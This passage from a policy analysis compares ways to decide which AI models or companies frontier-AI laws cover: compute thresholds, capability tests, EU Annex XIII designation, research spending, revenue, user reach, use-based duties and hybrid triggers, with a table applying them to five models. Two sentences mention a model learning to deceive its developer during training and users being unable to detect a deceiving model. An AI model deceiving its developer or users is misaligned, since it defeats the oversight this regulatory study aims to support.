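Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give three reasons for caution about triggers based on a model's capabilities. Experts disagree about which abilities and tendencies are dangerous and how to measure them. Some dangers, such as a model learning to deceive its developer, may arise during training, when they are hardest to detect. And if finding a danger brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for it. Ball and Ramakrishnan would still consider a capability trigger for a model that clearly showed certain highly dangerous abilities.

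The last objection is serious, but it depends on who does the testing. British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3's hacking ability before Moonshot released its weights, so Moonshot could not have avoided a finding by failing to investigate. The testing required specialists, and tests of long attacks need far larger token budgets than a set of exam questions. A regulator could not test every model this way, so it would still need a way to choose which ones to examine.

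The EU AI Act leaves the Commission to judge whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, using seven criteria in Annex XIII. One is training compute, which can be estimated from cost, time or energy use when a developer has published little. The other criteria allow the Commission to designate a model trained with less compute than a fixed threshold. But developers cannot predict the outcome because the criteria are unweighted, and outsiders cannot check a decision that depends partly on private data.

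### Which models are general-purpose

Before the Commission can designate a model, it has to establish that the model is general-purpose. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), another Joint Research Centre study, proposes a way to test this. The test scores a model in four areas: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Each score is the level of difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time.

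The levels would correspond to human performance. About one person in 1,000 can answer a level 3 question, and about one in 100,000 can answer a level 5 question. Nobody could afford to test enough people to confirm the highest levels directly, so Burden and colleagues suggest estimating those levels from easier questions.

The regulator then has to combine the four scores, and the result can depend on the method. Suppose a model reaches level 4 in three areas but only level 1 in the fourth, and the threshold is 3. Its ordinary average is 3.25, so it counts as general-purpose. The geometric mean, which penalises uneven scores, is 2.83, and the harmonic mean, which penalises them more, is 2.29, so the law would not cover the model under either. Burden and colleagues leave the choice of threshold and method to policymakers.

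This framework measures the breadth of a model's capabilities and does not identify dangerous models. An early step excludes any model that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks. That step would exclude a model that only reads protein sequences and predicts their properties, regardless of which properties it predicts.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to avoid classifying models. Their sample statute covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an example and say a legislature could choose another or count only spending on compute.

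Their argument is partly about risks that don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might have one model that acts very capably on its own but knows little biology, and a weaker one with dangerous biological knowledge. Each could be fairly safe alone but unsafe when combined with the other. Rules that apply to a particular model would cover these cases poorly.

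They compare AI companies with banks. What a drug maker does after a medicine leaves the factory seldom makes it riskier, so American law regulates medicines mainly product by product. But a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, so the law regulates much of finance by regulating the institutions. AI services are more like financial products, because the developer keeps changing and monitoring them. The comparison fits open-weight models less well, because once the weights are public, the developer has about as much control over a copy as a drug company has over a pill it has sold.

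A company trigger also avoids some awkward questions about which models the law covers. Suppose a regulated model discovers a much better network design, and the company uses it to train a successor with fewer operations than the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the successor should count as covered because of where its design came from, and what should happen if people did half the work. Under a company trigger, it also matters less what counts as a new model, since the company could report on all its models at regular intervals.

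Anthropic's disclosure strengthens this argument. A company that kept every training run below 10^26 operations would escape California's law, but it would still need a large budget for experiments, synthetic data and staff, all of which count towards annual spending. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could game the count for a single model if the rules left out discarded versions or repeated computations, and it recommends counting teacher models used in distillation. A company-wide spending total would include any of this work that the company had paid for, without the need to trace it to a particular model.

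The accounts would still cause disputes. The sample statute covers only research meant to produce models with broad abilities comparable to typical human cognition, so a large technology company would have to decide how much of its spending on chips, data centres and research staff counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with companies that split their spending among subsidiaries, because banking and labour law already treat related companies as one where necessary. Evasion would also be easy to notice, because there are perhaps five to ten American firms at the frontier.

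### Cheap models from small or foreign companies

Companies can generally tell in advance whether they will meet a spending trigger, because they plan their budgets. The trigger is reasonably simple for specialised AI companies to apply, and auditors can check it. It covers a low-cost model from a company that spends heavily, but not one from a company that spends little.

Moonshot probably falls in the second group. The Chinese estimate is that it has several thousand chips. If it ran 5,000 H100s all year at half their peak speed, they would perform about 8 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $55 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price. That price is optimistic and the number of chips is a guess, but salaries and data would have to cost many times as much as the chips to bring the total to $1 billion. Moonshot nevertheless published the strongest open-weight model of late 2026.

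Ball and Ramakrishnan write that if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, regulating the largest companies would still be necessary but might not be adequate. They say they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate the rest. They doubt that controls on using or possessing models would work for long without close international cooperation, and worry about what such controls would do to personal liberty. They most firmly support investing heavily in making infrastructure more resilient.

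Revenue is easier to measure than research spending. A company knows last year's revenue when the new year begins, and listed companies publish audited accounts. But a developer may earn very little revenue from a model whose weights it gives away, so a revenue test works particularly poorly for open-weight developers. It would cover Alibaba, Tencent and Amazon because of businesses that have little to do with their open models. It could apply to Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has only 6 billion active parameters, while leaving out a start-up with a much stronger model.

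Revenue alone cannot work as a trigger either, because a revenue threshold would cover every large supermarket chain. California and New York sensibly use revenue only to decide which frontier developers have the heavier duties.

A trigger based on research spending is also hard to enforce against foreign developers. An American auditor can inspect the books of a company in San Francisco, but a state agency has little hope of checking how much a private company in Beijing spent on research. If the company refused to comply, the state could do little about weights that people had already downloaded.

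### Counting users

The Joint Research Centre also published a proposal for measuring reach, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), which defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. This includes people who type questions into a chatbot but not those who only read articles it wrote, since otherwise almost every internet user would count.

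Every company that offers access to a model above a certain scale would report its monthly users to the regulator, which would add up the figures for each model. This could work for open-weight models that many companies host, because the hosts would report even if the developer did not. Röttger and colleagues expect the reporting duty to start at some thousands of users and to cover hundreds of hosting companies. A model's reach would start to count toward its classification at perhaps millions of users.

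They reject downloads as a substitute. A download count does not show how many people use the model, whether those people live in the EU or when they stop using it, and closed models have no downloads. They also leave out people who run a model only for themselves, because they expect this group to be too small to matter.

That is a sensible choice for the risks they have in mind. A chatbot with a slight political bias does little harm to any one person but may affect public debate if millions use it. But the choice makes reach nearly useless for catastrophic misuse, where the main concern may be one attacker with a private copy. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes".

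Having many users can still raise the chance that one of them has dangerous intentions. In the earlier invented example, 100,000 independent users of an open model were together more likely than not to cause a catastrophe. A threshold of a million users would not cover that model even if a host reported every user. Downloads might be a better rough measure, but the count would be high only after the weights had spread, and people can make further copies that nobody counts.

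A developer cannot know before release whether its model will meet a trigger based on reach, because it cannot know how popular the model will be. Companies can count registered users fairly easily, but outsiders would depend on their reports. A reach trigger can cover a popular model that cost little to train, but popularity is almost no guide to how dangerous a model is.

### Regulating uses

The law could also impose duties on people who use models for sensitive purposes, such as deciding who gets a loan or a job, instead of regulating the models themselves. A lender would then have the same duties however much compute was used to train its model.

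A trigger based on use makes sense when the harm comes from the use. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that rules against algorithmic discrimination concern different systems and companies from other AI rules, and so need different criteria. A state has no reason to choose one trigger for all its AI laws.

Use-based rules can be complicated. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems involved in important decisions about people. The bill defined such decisions so broadly that an employer advertising a job on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the ad. Many more organisations use AI than develop it, so a vague definition here would burden far more people than a vague definition of a frontier model.

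Rules triggered by use face a more basic difficulty with catastrophic risk, because an attacker who has downloaded a model will not comply with a duty to file an impact assessment. Users are also unlikely to be able to detect that a model is deceiving them, and the cause of the deception probably lies in its training. Criminal law already forbids murder and sabotage, but it takes effect mainly after the harm is done. Duties on particular suppliers, such as companies that sell synthetic DNA, are more promising.

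A business usually knows in advance what it intends to use AI for, and an inspector can check its records. Use-based rules therefore meet two of California's tests reasonably well for lawful users. They also cover models that cost little to train, but only when the user has some reason to comply.

### Combining triggers

Legislators can require a company to meet every trigger, which narrows a law's coverage, or any one of them, which widens it. California applies its heavier duties to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in revenue. The revenue condition can only reduce the number of companies subject to those duties. To cover models that a compute threshold misses, a law needs another trigger that a model or company can meet instead.

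Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest several hybrid triggers. A statute could cover any company that had trained one large model and regulate all its risky activities, including smaller models and internal security. They consider this a sensible intermediate step towards a trigger based only on the company. It would close the gap in California's law that leaves out a frontier developer's smaller models, though it still wouldn't cover a company with no model above the threshold. Alternatively, a statute could cover companies that either passed a compute threshold or spent enough on research.

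Heim and Koessler defend a compute threshold followed by evaluation. This works only if the threshold is low enough, since evaluators never see the models below it. The cost of evaluation affects how low the threshold can be. At Heim and Koessler's price for compute, a training run of 10^24 operations costs about $700,000, and even the full set of benchmarks that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose would add less than 1 per cent. A legislature could set the threshold at 10^24 operations, require only the cheap tests at first, and reserve expensive tests of hacking or biology skills for models that did well on them. The law would then cover many more developers, but most would have to do very little.

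The weakness is that a developer would know about the cheap tests before training but would learn only from their results whether the heavier duties apply. That is probably acceptable for an evaluation before release, but less so for protecting the weights against theft, which should begin during training. A law could address this by requiring basic security from every developer above the first threshold, or by asking developers to forecast their results.

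Any such system also needs people who can run the tests. California's approach, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify", lets companies design their own safety practices while the state checks what they claim. In the Carnegie report of November 2026, Scott Singer, Ziosi and eleven co-authors recommend that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The first recommendation matters most for the choice of trigger, because a capability test in a statute has little value if only the developers can run it. The state also favoured independent testing in its own review, published eight days later.

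If AI systems automate research and quickly find more efficient training methods, a compute threshold goes out of date faster, and a small company may need less money to produce a strong model. Triggers based on company size would then also become less effective, although more slowly if the experiments remained expensive.

### Five models under each trigger

The table applies the triggers to five cases, each judged at the time of its release. The third is a Claude model that was at the frontier when Anthropic released it in 2026 and is assumed to have taken 7 × 10^25 operations to train. The last is a hypothetical model that a small company trained on protein sequences with 2 × 10^23 operations. "Probably", "possibly" and "unclear" mark judgements, because nobody has run all these tests on all these models.

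| Trigger | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | 2026 Claude model | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Small biological model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | No | No | No | Probably not | No |
| More than 10^25 operations | Yes | No | Yes | Probably | No |
| General benchmark index | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on the reference model | No |
| Test for a particular danger | Probably not | Probably not | Possibly | Possibly, for hacking | Possibly, for biology |
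| General-purpose under Burden and colleagues' framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Designation under Annex XIII | Not needed, above 10^25 | Possible | Not needed, above 10^25 | Possible, if needed | No |
| Research spending above $1 billion a year | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Revenue above $500 million a year | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Millions of monthly users | Unclear | Unclear | Probably | Unclear | No |
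| High-risk use | Only in listed uses | Only in listed uses | Only in listed uses | Only in listed uses | Only in listed uses |
| More than 10^25 operations, then benchmark index | No | No | Yes | Depends on the reference model | No |
| More than 10^24 operations, then benchmark index | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on the reference model | No |
| More than 10^26 operations or research spending above $1 billion | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Probably not | No |

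The Claude model is the easiest to cover. Its training run used 7 × 10^25 operations, which is below a 10^26 threshold, but a lower threshold, a benchmark index or a spending test would each include it. All three would work because Anthropic is a rich company, its model is very capable, and the training run was still large by most standards. A legislature worried only about efficient models from leading American companies can therefore choose whichever trigger is cheapest to administer.

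The triggers differ more clearly on Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. Llama ranks higher on compute and spending, which measure what a developer put into a model, but DeepSeek-V3 ranks higher on the index, which measures the result. This difference between inputs and results is also why advance knowledge conflicts with the fourth test. A developer knows its budget and planned compute before it has a model, but those figures won't identify a dangerous model trained with little money and compute. A trigger that covers such a model has to use evidence that appears later, or set the first threshold so low that many harmless models have to go through the tests. Neither Llama nor DeepSeek-V3 seems to have been dangerous enough for the choice to matter much at the time.

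The disagreement matters more for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A spending test probably leaves it out because the test is based on much the same assumption as the frontier-concentration view, that serious risk comes from a few large organisations, with the largest budgets replacing the largest training runs. An index might cover the model if the regulator counts a lag of about three months as close enough to the frontier. If the law is meant to warn about new abilities, leaving Moonshot out may be tolerable, since a closed model usually has them first. If it is meant to keep a fixed ability away from attackers, then however far ahead the best closed model may be, what matters is whether Kimi has that ability, because attackers can get a copy of Kimi for free.

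Almost every trigger in the table misses the biological model, including those that do best with the other four. A general index would give it a very low score or be unable to test it, and the European framework would exclude it as too narrow. Only a test for biological danger might identify it, and someone would first have to know the model existed. The executive order's lapsed biological threshold of 10^23 operations would have covered it before training ended, along with many models that seemed harmless. A legislature that revived that threshold would therefore need an inexpensive second stage for biology, like the one Hobbhahn and colleagues designed for general ability.
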